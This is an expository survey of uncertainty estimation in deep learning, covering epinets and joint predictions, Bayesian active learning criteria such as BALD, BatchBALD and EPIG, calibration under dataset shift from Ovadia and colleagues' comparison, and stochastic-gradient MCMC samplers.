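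A joint prediction assigns a probability to each combination of labels. An ordinary network can only multiply its separate predictions, which gives 1/4 to every pair in both cases. An epistemic neural network has an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index, and holds it fixed across all the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$ before averaging:

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_\theta(x_t, z)\bigr)_{y_t}$$

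In a deep ensemble, $z$ is the member's index. If both people answer "rabbit", the joint log loss is 1.39 for a model that treats the labels as independent and 0.69 for one that predicts that they will agree. Both models have a loss of 0.69 on a single label.

An agent may need joint predictions over several tries to choose the best action. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a bandit in which all but one of the actions pay 1 or 0 with equal probability on every try. The remaining action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent should try that action first and keep choosing it if it pays. But every action has a predicted payoff of 0.5 on any single try, so an agent that predicts each try separately has to guess which action to test. A joint prediction for two tries is enough to identify it. Osband and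 colleagues proved more generally that a model with a small loss on separate predictions can lead to decisions no better than random ones, while a small enough loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly the best expected reward.

The epinet is a small network designed to give good joint predictions with little computation. It takes $z$ and the last hidden layer of a large trained network, and adds a correction to the large network's logits. It includes a randomized prior function. The large network runs only once per input, however many values of $z$ one tries. On ImageNet, the epinet had a much better joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. It hardly changed the usual scores, which are the error rate and the loss on single images. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports that epinets made much better joint predictions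 than an ensemble in tests of robustness.

Unlike those experiments, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tested agents that make decisions. It used several methods for Thompson sampling in bandits and small reinforcement learning problems. Methods with better joint predictions tended to earn more reward, and the epinet did at least as well as large ensembles while using far less computation. The problems were artificial, and the bandit rewards came from randomly generated networks.

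In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested the epinet in Facebook's Reels video service, on videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen. Only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like, and a system that initially underrates a new video may never show it and so never correct the mistake. Thompson sampling with the epinet improved traffic, like rates and completion rates over a greedy system, which always recommended the videos its network rated highest. The trial is evidence that exploring with an epinet beats the greedy system, but it didn't compare the epinet with other ways of estimating uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues judged that deep ensembles needed too much computation at that scale, and they dismissed MC dropout on the basis of earlier work.

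## Do the uncertainty estimates help choose which data to label?

Labelling data often costs more than collecting it. A hospital may have thousands of scans but only a few specialists who can diagnose them. Active learning uses the model to help choose which examples people label. It trains a network on a small labelled set, scores the examples in a large unlabelled pool using a rule called the acquisition function, sends the highest-scoring examples to a person to label, adds them to the training set and trains the network again.

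This loop also tests estimates of epistemic uncertainty in practice. If an estimate measures what the network has not yet learned, labelling the examples where the estimate is highest should improve accuracy faster than labelling the same number of examples chosen at random.

### Looking for disagreement

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over weights. Computing this directly means updating the posterior for every candidate and every possible answer, which is 10,000 updates for 1,000 images in ten classes. They avoided the updates because the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which depends only on current predictions:

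$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\bigl[p(y \mid x, D)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\bigl[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\bigr]$$

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) scores each example by the epistemic part of its predictive entropy. A smudged digit scores zero if every sampled network gives it even odds of being a 3 or an 8, because its label would not help to decide between the networks. If half of the networks give a 3 probability 1 and the other half give an 8 probability 1, the score is 1 bit and the label rules out half of them.

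Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on Gaussian processes. In one artificial dataset, a block of noisy points lay on the boundary between two classes. Choosing points by total entropy did poorly there because total entropy doesn't distinguish noise from ignorance. On many of the real datasets, however, it did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

### Digits and skin lesions

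Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, applied BALD to image networks, using MC dropout to sample the weights. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, used another 100 to tune the weight decay, and left the rest of the training images in the pool. They then used the network to choose ten images from the pool in each of 100 rounds. The table shows how many images they had to acquire, averaged over three runs.

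| Acquisition function | 10% test error | 5% test error |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Variation ratio (one minus the highest probability) | 120 | 295 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Average standard deviation of the class probabilities | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice to reach 5% error. It's hard to attribute this gain to isolating epistemic uncertainty, because the variation ratio and predictive entropy, which measure total uncertainty, did about as well. The standard deviation across dropout passes, which reflects only disagreement between the passes, was not much better than random choice.

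Gal and colleagues also ran three of these rules on a deterministic network, which used dropout in training but not for predictions. The MC dropout version reached higher accuracy early on and stayed ahead, and they attribute this to its epistemic uncertainty. The result was almost inevitable for BALD, because a single set of weights produces no disagreement to measure, so every image scores zero and BALD has no basis for choosing. With the other two rules, some of the advantage may come from averaging predictions at test time rather than from choosing better images.

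Their medical test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. They set aside 100 benign and 100 malignant images for testing and started training on 80 benign and 20 malignant ones, which left 600 in the pool. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and added 100 images from the pool to its training set at a time. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. The AUC rose faster with BALD than with random choice. After four rounds, BALD's AUC was higher than that of a model trained on the whole pool, which scored 0.71 on one test split and 0.75 on the other.

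Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD may have avoided lesions with unreliable labels. It also picked more malignant images, which made up only about 9% of the pool, so a better balance between the classes may explain some of the gain. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the experiment had only two test splits and no comparison with predictive entropy.

### Better choices or better predictions?

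*The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, 2018) compared five-network ensembles with 25 passes of MC dropout and with one ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, each method started with 500 labelled images and added 2,000 at a time. The ensemble and MC dropout chose images by variation ratio, defined here as the share of members or passes that do not vote for the most popular class. The single network used predictive entropy. The table shows the average number of labels needed over five runs.

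| Method | 80% accuracy: chosen | 80%: random | 85% accuracy: chosen | 85%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 4,718 | 6,032 | 7,053 | 9,613 |
| MC dropout | 6,255 | 7,470 | 9,888 | 13,248 |
| One network | 6,711 | 7,661 | 9,959 | 13,300 |

The ensemble was clearly the best, but it was also far ahead when the images to label were chosen at random. Compared with random choice, using uncertainty to choose the images reduced the number of labels needed for 85% accuracy by 27% for the ensemble and 25% for each of the other two methods. The ensemble's lead at 85% therefore came almost entirely from more accurate predictions. For 80% accuracy, the reductions were 22% for the ensemble and 16% and 12% for the others, which suggests that the ensemble chose better images early on. MC dropout was hardly better than the single network at 85%, and at 87.5% it needed more labels than the single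 network (13,388 against 12,453).

Using a smaller network, Beluch and colleagues tested the quality of the choices separately by swapping the selected images between methods. MC dropout trained on the ensemble's images did almost as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on MC dropout's images did only slightly better than MC dropout. This is good evidence that the ensemble's choices were better in that setting. Giving all members the same starting weights made the ensemble significantly worse, and shrinking its networks to the size that dropout leaves active lowered its performance to roughly that of MC dropout.

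The gains also appeared on larger problems. With 280,000 ImageNet labels, the ensemble reached 49.4% accuracy when the images were chosen using its uncertainty estimates and 47.0% when they were chosen at random, although each figure comes from a single run. On 21,000 photographs of retinas, choosing images by uncertainty raised the AUC for detecting diabetic eye disease from 0.965 to 0.983. However, Beluch and colleagues found no improvement from using only the epistemic part of MC dropout's uncertainty.

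### Asking the same question twice

Retraining after every label takes too long, so researchers usually label images in batches. Filling each batch with the images that have the highest BALD scores can waste labels, because near-duplicates have nearly the same score.

Choosing images by adding up their BALD scores can select duplicates. Suppose an ensemble has four members, A, B, C and D, each certain of its answers. Images 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and for both, A and B predict "cat" while C and D predict "dog". For image 3, A and C predict "cat" while B and D predict "dog". Each image has a BALD score of 1 bit, so images 1 and 2 together score 2 bits, the same as images 1 and 3. But once the label of image 1 has ruled out two members, the label of image 2 adds nothing, while the label of image 3 identifies which remaining member is right. If the members were slightly less certain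 about image 3, its score would be lower and BALD would pick the two copies.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum with the mutual information between the weights and all $b$ labels in the batch together:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, w \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, D)$$

This gives 1 bit for the copies and 2 bits for images 1 and 3. Like the joint predictions that Osband and colleagues recommended, it requires the same sampled weights for every image in the batch. Kirsch and colleagues therefore switched off the same units for all the images in each dropout pass.

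Trying every possible batch is infeasible, so BatchBALD adds one image at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most. An image adds less to the score as the batch grows, and Kirsch and colleagues used this to prove that the resulting batch scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible. The joint score still takes a lot of computation, because ten images in ten classes have $10^{10}$ possible combinations of labels. After about the fourth image, they therefore estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed an approximation for large batches that needs less computation.

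Kirsch and colleagues tested the problem directly by making three slightly noisy copies of every MNIST training image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still did well. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels for 90% accuracy and 200 for 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for BALD. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD did not beat random choice even with batches of five, but BatchBALD did. The gain was smaller with a pretrained network on CINIC-10, a mixture of CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet pictures. There BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels for 59% accuracy, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed.

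Gal and colleagues needed 335 labels to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST when they used the BALD rule to choose which images to label. Kirsch and colleagues needed only 250 with the same rule. They attributed the difference to changes in architecture, settings and retraining. Those changes saved 85 labels, more than the 50 saved by switching from BALD to BatchBALD.

### Learning about irrelevant inputs

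BALD counts all information about the weights equally, even if it has no effect on the predictions anyone needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with a Gaussian process. Someone needs predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 but collects observations at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the BALD score of these observations tends to infinity, while the information they give about the needed predictions tends to zero.

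Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of an input $x_*$ drawn at random from the inputs that matter:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\bigl[I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\bigr]$$

In the example with four members, suppose the only input that matters is one where A and B predict "cat" and C and D predict "dog". The label of image 1 would leave only members that agree on this input, so its EPIG is 1 bit. The label of image 3 would leave one member that predicts "cat" and one that predicts "dog", so its EPIG is zero, although BALD gives both images 1 bit.

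Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs and a budget of 50 labels. With 100,000 points in the pool, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting extreme points. Larger pools contain more outliers, so BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though the pool's distribution stayed the same. EPIG did not have this problem.

On MNIST, EPIG beat both BALD and random choice. Its lead over BALD was largest when the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still performed well when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the pool, so it doesn't seem to need precise knowledge of the task. They also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about images, in which BALD beat random choice only after the researchers removed a substantial part of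 the pool.

*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not account for how a label would help to learn the model's hyperparameters, such as those that control how smooth a function is.

These results show that active learning is only an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. BALD can choose poor data to label even if it correctly identifies the inputs where the model's epistemic uncertainty is highest. Giving strange inputs high scores wastes labels in active learning, but a system needs those scores to flag the inputs to a person.

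### Is it better than choosing at random?

Better training can shrink the differences between acquisition functions. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) compared several on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. Every method clearly beat random choice without augmentation, the best by 3.2%. Augmentation greatly raised accuracy for all of them, and they then performed largely the same. Beluch and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks without augmentation, so their gain there might have been smaller with better training.

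Comparisons with random sampling also need many repetitions. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a survey which found that the reported performance of random sampling differed by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Many claimed gains are smaller than that. In one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), the final accuracy was 61.9% for random sampling, 62.8% for BALD and 63.1% for BatchBALD. Core-set selection, which spreads the labels across the data without using uncertainty, reached 64.0%.

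Active learning may be least reliable when the unlabeled data differ from the training data, which is also when a measure of missing knowledge should help most. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) tested this on predictions of formation energy, a chemical property. Choosing the examples where predictions from a committee of tree-based models differed most was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

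Active selection may also help less with pretrained models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies how to choose pairs of a language model's answers for preference labels, which record the better answer in each pair. It suggests that a strong pretrained model may already produce answers so varied and relevant that active selection adds little.

*probly* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods in active learning. On tabular data, none of them beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, which picks the inputs where the two most probable classes are closest in probability. Most did not even beat an ordinary model with inputs picked at random. Calibration methods, which capture only aleatoric uncertainty, did best, possibly because this uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help to place the boundary. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty,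 as it had on MNIST in 2017. Ensembles did well mainly because they predicted better. Even with inputs picked at random, they matched the ordinary model with margin sampling.

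## Which methods stayed calibrated under dataset shift in 2019?

None of the methods stayed fully calibrated. In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the test data moved further from the training data. Deep ensembles usually deteriorated least, though not on every dataset or by every measure.

### Seven methods and six datasets

Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and mean-field variational inference trained with Flipout. They also tried two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They left out methods with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, because some need examples of such inputs in advance.

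| Dataset | Task | Altered inputs | Inputs from unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise digits | Rotated or shifted digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort photographs into 10 classes | 16 types of distortion | House numbers |
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 16 types of distortion | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | Sort messages into 10 newsgroups | – | 10 other newsgroups, unrelated sentences |
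| Criteo | Predict clicks on advertisements | Randomly replaced categories | – |
| Bacterial DNA | Recognise 10 classes of bacteria | – | 60 other classes |

On every dataset except ImageNet, Ovadia et al. (2019) tuned settings such as the dropout rate separately for each method to maximise the log-likelihood on validation data. This tests dropout more fairly than choosing the rate by hand, although the validation data contained no altered inputs.

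The distortions came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The main set has 15 types, which imitate noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each type has five strengths, and the set ranges from barely noticeable to destructive. Four extra types, including Gaussian blur, are for checking a model during development. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, including Gaussian blur. Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these distortions, because the benchmark tests how networks cope with unfamiliar ones.

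Hendrycks and Dietterich measured error rates, not calibration. On clean ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet. But distorting the photographs raised the ResNet-50's error rate by about 5% more than it raised AlexNet's. Doing well on clean data therefore didn't make a network more robust, and Ovadia and colleagues found much the same for calibration.

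### Distorted photographs

Applying every distortion at every strength makes 80 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows the ECE quartiles and the median Brier score across these versions.

| Method | ECE: 25th percentile | ECE: median | ECE: 75th percentile | Brier: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
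| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 |

(These Brier scores must be sums over the ten classes, because an average over ten classes cannot exceed 0.2.)

At the 75th percentile, the single network's confidence differed from its accuracy by almost 29 percentage points on average. The deep ensemble's average gap was 11 points, which is much better but still a serious error for a system that uses confidence to decide when to abstain.

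The ensemble had an advantage in calibration only on the more heavily distorted images. MC dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, and at the 25th percentile dropout, temperature scaling and variational inference were all better calibrated. Averaging ten networks may have made the ensemble underconfident on nearly clean images. From the 25th to the 75th percentile, ECE rose by a factor of about eight for dropout and temperature scaling, and by a factor of three and a half for the ensemble.

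Ovadia and colleagues conclude that, as the shift increases, methods that account for epistemic uncertainty significantly outperform temperature scaling. This is clearly true of the ensemble, but the ECE at the 75th percentile gives little support for it in the case of dropout (0.174) or variational inference (0.187), since temperature scaling had 0.180. Both methods had better Brier scores than temperature scaling, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy.

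Ovadia and colleagues could not simply convert the standard architecture into a variational network, so they put distributions on the weights of only some layers, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function. The variational network's CIFAR-10 results therefore reflect these changes as well as its inference method.

The published quartiles of negative log-likelihood (NLL) for CIFAR-10 appear to be in reverse order. The single network's NLL is listed as 2.356 at the 25th percentile and 0.578 at the 75th, but a lower percentile cannot have a higher value. With the two labels swapped, the ensemble has the best NLL at all three quartiles.

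In 2026, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a slightly different network, ensembles of four networks, and only the strongest distortions. Its results for single networks, dropout and deep ensembles closely matched the 2019 results.

### Why temperature scaling stops working

A temperature fitted to clean validation data can be wrong for altered inputs. Suppose a two-class network typically has a gap of 4 between its logits on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right only 93.5% of the time. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the gap to 2.67 and the confidence to 0.935, which matches the accuracy. On blurred images the gap shrinks to 3 but accuracy falls to 65%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.88, and lowering it to 0.65 would take a temperature of 4.8. Fitting a new temperature would require enough labelled blurred images, and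 a system already in use may not have any.

On the rotated digits, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than every method except the plain single network. On the advertising data it was worse than the single network too, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385, possibly because the network was underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which raises confidence on all inputs, including scrambled ones, where it should fall.

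Temperature scaling gave the highest predictive entropy of all the methods when a CIFAR-10 network received images of house numbers. This is weak evidence that it detects unknown classes, because a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy for familiar images.

The problem also appears in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on geospatial data by adding medium-strength clouds to the images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed one model's expected calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Deep ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large.

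### Better calibration, worse predictions

On ImageNet, the ensemble did best on every measure in the table. Ovadia and colleagues left out full variational inference because they had trouble getting it to work on a dataset of that size.

| Method | ECE: median | ECE: 75th percentile | Brier: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
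| MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |

MC dropout was much better calibrated than the single network but had a worse Brier score. This can happen when a method's confidence matches its accuracy more closely but its predictions are less informative. For example, a two-class network that is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score, summed over both classes, of 0.34. A network that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.42.

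ImageNet was also the one dataset without tuning, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage. Even so, the ImageNet results contradict two of Ovadia and colleagues' summary statements about the image experiments. They write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but its Brier score was worse than those of temperature scaling and last-layer dropout. They also write that last-layer dropout did worse than the single network on shifted data, but on ImageNet it did better on both ECE and Brier score.

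### Digits and advertisements

Variational inference did best under shift on the MNIST digits. It was the least accurate method on ordinary test digits, but it had by far the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated. It was generally less confident than the other methods, and when it was highly confident, it was more often right. Its predictions also had higher entropy on letters, which most of the other methods classified confidently. The ranking on digits did not hold on any of the larger datasets, so MNIST results are a poor guide to choosing a method for other data.

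The advertising data contain 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, roughly as if old categories had disappeared and new ones had taken their place. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of randomization, but dropout did better once the probability exceeded 60%. Dropout also had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, while the ensemble (0.100) was slightly worse than the single network (0.097).

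Ovadia and colleagues also split the Brier score into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate likely clicks from unlikely ones. Which method was best calibrated on these data depended on the measure used. Ensembles were better calibrated than the other methods over most of the range when measured by reliability, but ranked in the middle by ECE.

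Variational inference failed on this dataset. Its median Brier score was 0.512, its ECE was 0.254 and its NLL was 7.479, and each score was the same at all three quartiles. These are roughly the scores of a model that predicts "no click" with near certainty every time. Such a model is wrong on the roughly 25.6% of examples that are clicks, and each mistake adds 2 to the summed Brier score.

### Unknown newsgroups and bacteria

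In the newsgroup experiment, a small text classifier was trained on ten of the 20 newsgroups. Ovadia and colleagues describe messages from the other ten as shifted, but these messages are OOD inputs in the sense used here. The ensemble was the only method whose predictions had consistently higher entropy on these messages than on familiar ones. It also had the best accuracy at high confidence when the test set mixed familiar and unfamiliar text. The two last-layer methods did worse than the single network, with more confident mistakes.

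The ensemble also did best on bacterial DNA, where the test set mixed the ten known classes with 60 unknown ones. But fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Is it only because ten networks are bigger than one?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. At medium and high levels of distortion, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the narrower ones.

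This control is useful but limited, because doubling the filters makes most layers only about four times as large, well short of ten times. Later work has also claimed that larger single models can match ensembles.

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on blurred photographs and found little improvement beyond five.

In the paper's summary of memory and computing requirements, $m$ is the size or computation of the whole network, $d$ is the same quantity for the last layer, and $k$ is the number of networks or random passes.

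| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | $m$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer dropout | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m$ |
| MC dropout | $mk$ | $m$ |
| Variational inference | $mk$ | $2m$ |
| Deep ensemble | $mk$ | $mk$ |

Temperature scaling adds only one run of the network over the validation data. Last-layer dropout also adds little computation. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the network's computation, drawing 128 samples takes only 2.27 times as much computation as a single prediction.

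On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dropout averaged the outputs of 128 passes for each prediction while the ensemble averaged ten, so dropout used almost 13 times as much computation. Five dropout passes would have given nearly the same result with half the ensemble's computation. The ensemble needs more storage and training than dropout.

### From synthetic streets to real ones

In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested a shift closer to practice than distorted photographs. They trained networks only on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on real ones. In one task, the network received an image and laser depth measurements for a few percent of its pixels, and had to estimate the depth of the rest. In the other, it labelled each pixel as road, pavement, car or one of 16 other classes.

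Gustafsson and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, for fixing the number of ensemble members. The criticism is only partly fair, since Ovadia and colleagues varied the number in their appendix. But they tested only classification, so Gustafsson and colleagues added to their work by including a depth task.

For depth estimation, the calibration measure compares how often prediction intervals should contain the true depth with how often they do. If intervals that should contain it for 80% of pixels do so for only 60%, the error at that level is 0.2. Gustafsson and colleagues added up these errors over 100 levels. They also measured whether the most uncertain pixels have the largest errors, which is a separate property because a network can rank its pixels perfectly by error and still be overconfident about all of them.

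In Gustafsson and colleagues' plots, the ensemble's calibration on the depth task improved as they added networks, but MC dropout's got worse as they added passes. The spread between dropout passes therefore made the intervals less reliable than those from a single pass, which estimates only the noise. The ensemble also ranked the pixels better on this task, whatever the number of networks or passes. On the labelling task, both methods improved at first. The ensemble went from clear overconfidence to slight underconfidence, but dropout stopped improving while still somewhat overconfident.

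To measure how much results varied by chance, Gustafsson and colleagues trained 33 networks for the depth task and 26 for the labelling task, then formed many different ensembles from them. They tested dropout less thoroughly, using a rate of 0.5 in both tasks. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap between dropout and ensembles on individual tasks, but they consider it an advantage that ensembles need no such tuning.

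### How much is a method worth in networks?

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued that many of the usual measures cannot rank methods reliably. They tested only unaltered images, but their criticism also applies to some of the results under shift.

Plots of accuracy against confidence, which Ovadia and colleagues used for the newsgroup and bacteria datasets, can mislead. Suppose two networks rank a set of two-class inputs identically, but one has logits half as large. Fewer of its predictions exceed a confidence of 0.9, and those that do are the ones most likely to be right, so it looks more accurate at that threshold even though it is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues recommend discarding the same number of predictions from each model instead.

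Comparing models by how well their uncertainty detects their own mistakes can also mislead, because each model makes different mistakes and is therefore tested on a different task. A good model whose few errors are all on nearly impossible images can score worse than a poor model with many obvious errors.

The ECE has a bias that varies between models, so a difference in ECE may not reflect a difference in calibration. Ashukha and colleagues also tested a refined version of the ECE, and its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and another setting.

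Proper scores such as log-likelihood are safer, but they can also be misleading if some of the models have a bad temperature. In one test, each member of an ImageNet ensemble received a different random crop of the image. This improved accuracy but made the log-likelihood worse until temperature scaling was applied, after which the log-likelihood was better too. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods only after giving each its best temperature. On CIFAR-10, this removed most of the advantage that dropout and variational inference had over a single network, except in one architecture.

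Ovadia and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the single network, so their comparison doesn't meet this standard. Still, their main result doesn't depend on the ECE. The ensemble had the best NLL at every quartile on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the advertising data, and the best Brier score at eight of those nine quartiles. A temperature fitted on clean data might have changed the smaller differences.

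To make the scores easier to interpret, Ashukha and colleagues calculated each method's deep ensemble equivalent, the number of networks a deep ensemble would need to match its score. On ImageNet, a single network has an NLL of 0.935 at its best temperature and an ensemble of five has 0.823. Averaging 50 samples from a variational network gives 0.920, equivalent to an ensemble of 1.2 networks.

| Method on ImageNet | 5 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
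|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Variational inference | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Snapshot and fast geometric ensembles save the weights at several points in one long training run. Snapshot ensembles use longer cycles between saves, which lets the weights move further apart. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 100 dropout passes matched a deep ensemble of 1.1 to 1.5 networks, and 100 variational samples matched one of 1.3 to 2.6.

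Ashukha and colleagues conclude that methods confined to the region around one optimum cannot predict as well as methods that use weights from several optima. On CIFAR, methods that save weights during training matched a deep ensemble with two to five times fewer training passes through the data. But they needed many more saved networks, so predictions took up to 25 times as much computation.

The low figures for variational inference may understate what a Bayesian method can do. Ashukha and colleagues multiplied most of the KL term by 0.001 on ImageNet and by 0.0001 or less on CIFAR to stop the networks from underfitting, so the result no longer approximates the original posterior. Their dropout networks also had few dropout layers, though adding more had made the results worse in one architecture.

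Ashukha and colleagues got surprisingly good results with a much simpler method, averaging one ordinary ImageNet network's predictions over 50 random crops of each image. This lowered its NLL from 0.938 to 0.805, close to the 0.788 of an ensemble of 50 networks that each saw the standard central crop. The variational network also scored 0.805 with random crops, so its distribution over weights added no further improvement. The ensemble reached 0.739 with random crops.

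## What does a close approximation to the true posterior predict?

Variational inference and MC dropout may have performed worse than ensembles because they approximate the posterior badly. But the posterior itself may also predict badly, in which case a better approximation would not help. The comparison by Ovadia and colleagues could not settle this, because it included no method known to be close to the posterior. Two studies, published in 2020 and 2021, drew weights from the posterior as accurately as they could, but reached different conclusions about how well it predicts.

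### Walking through the posterior

Sampling methods move the weights around so that, in the long run, the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. They use an energy function, which is low where the posterior probability is high:

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Ordinary training with weight decay moves downhill on this function and stops near a minimum. Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011), kept the weights moving by adding random noise to each step. Their method, SGLD, uses the update

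$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat U$ estimates the energy from a minibatch. If the batch holds $n$ of the $N$ training examples, one multiplies its part of the gradient by $N/n$, which makes the estimate correct on average.

Two errors make the samples spread too widely. One comes from taking finite steps instead of moving continuously, and the other from the minibatches, whose random choice adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a Gaussian with variance 1, and the minibatch gradient has variance $V$. The samples then have variance

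$$\frac{1 + \eta V/2}{1 - \eta/2}$$

With $V = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this is 1.51, so the sampler overstates the variance by about half. With $\eta = 0.0001$ it is 1.005, but the weights then need about 100 times as many steps to move the same distance. Welling and Teh showed that the samples converge to the true posterior if the step size shrinks gradually.

*Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) gives the weights a momentum $m$, so that they keep moving in a consistent direction instead of wandering. This method is known as SGHMC. In a common version, each step of size $h$ computes

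$$m_t = (1 - h\gamma)\,m_{t-1} - h\,\nabla\hat U(w_{t-1}) + \sqrt{2\gamma h}\;\epsilon_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + h\,m_t$$

The friction $\gamma$ is needed because minibatch noise would otherwise speed up the weights without limit. Chen and colleagues compare this to a hockey puck in a random wind, which drifts far away on ice but not on asphalt. Without the $\epsilon_t$ term, the update is ordinary SGD with momentum.

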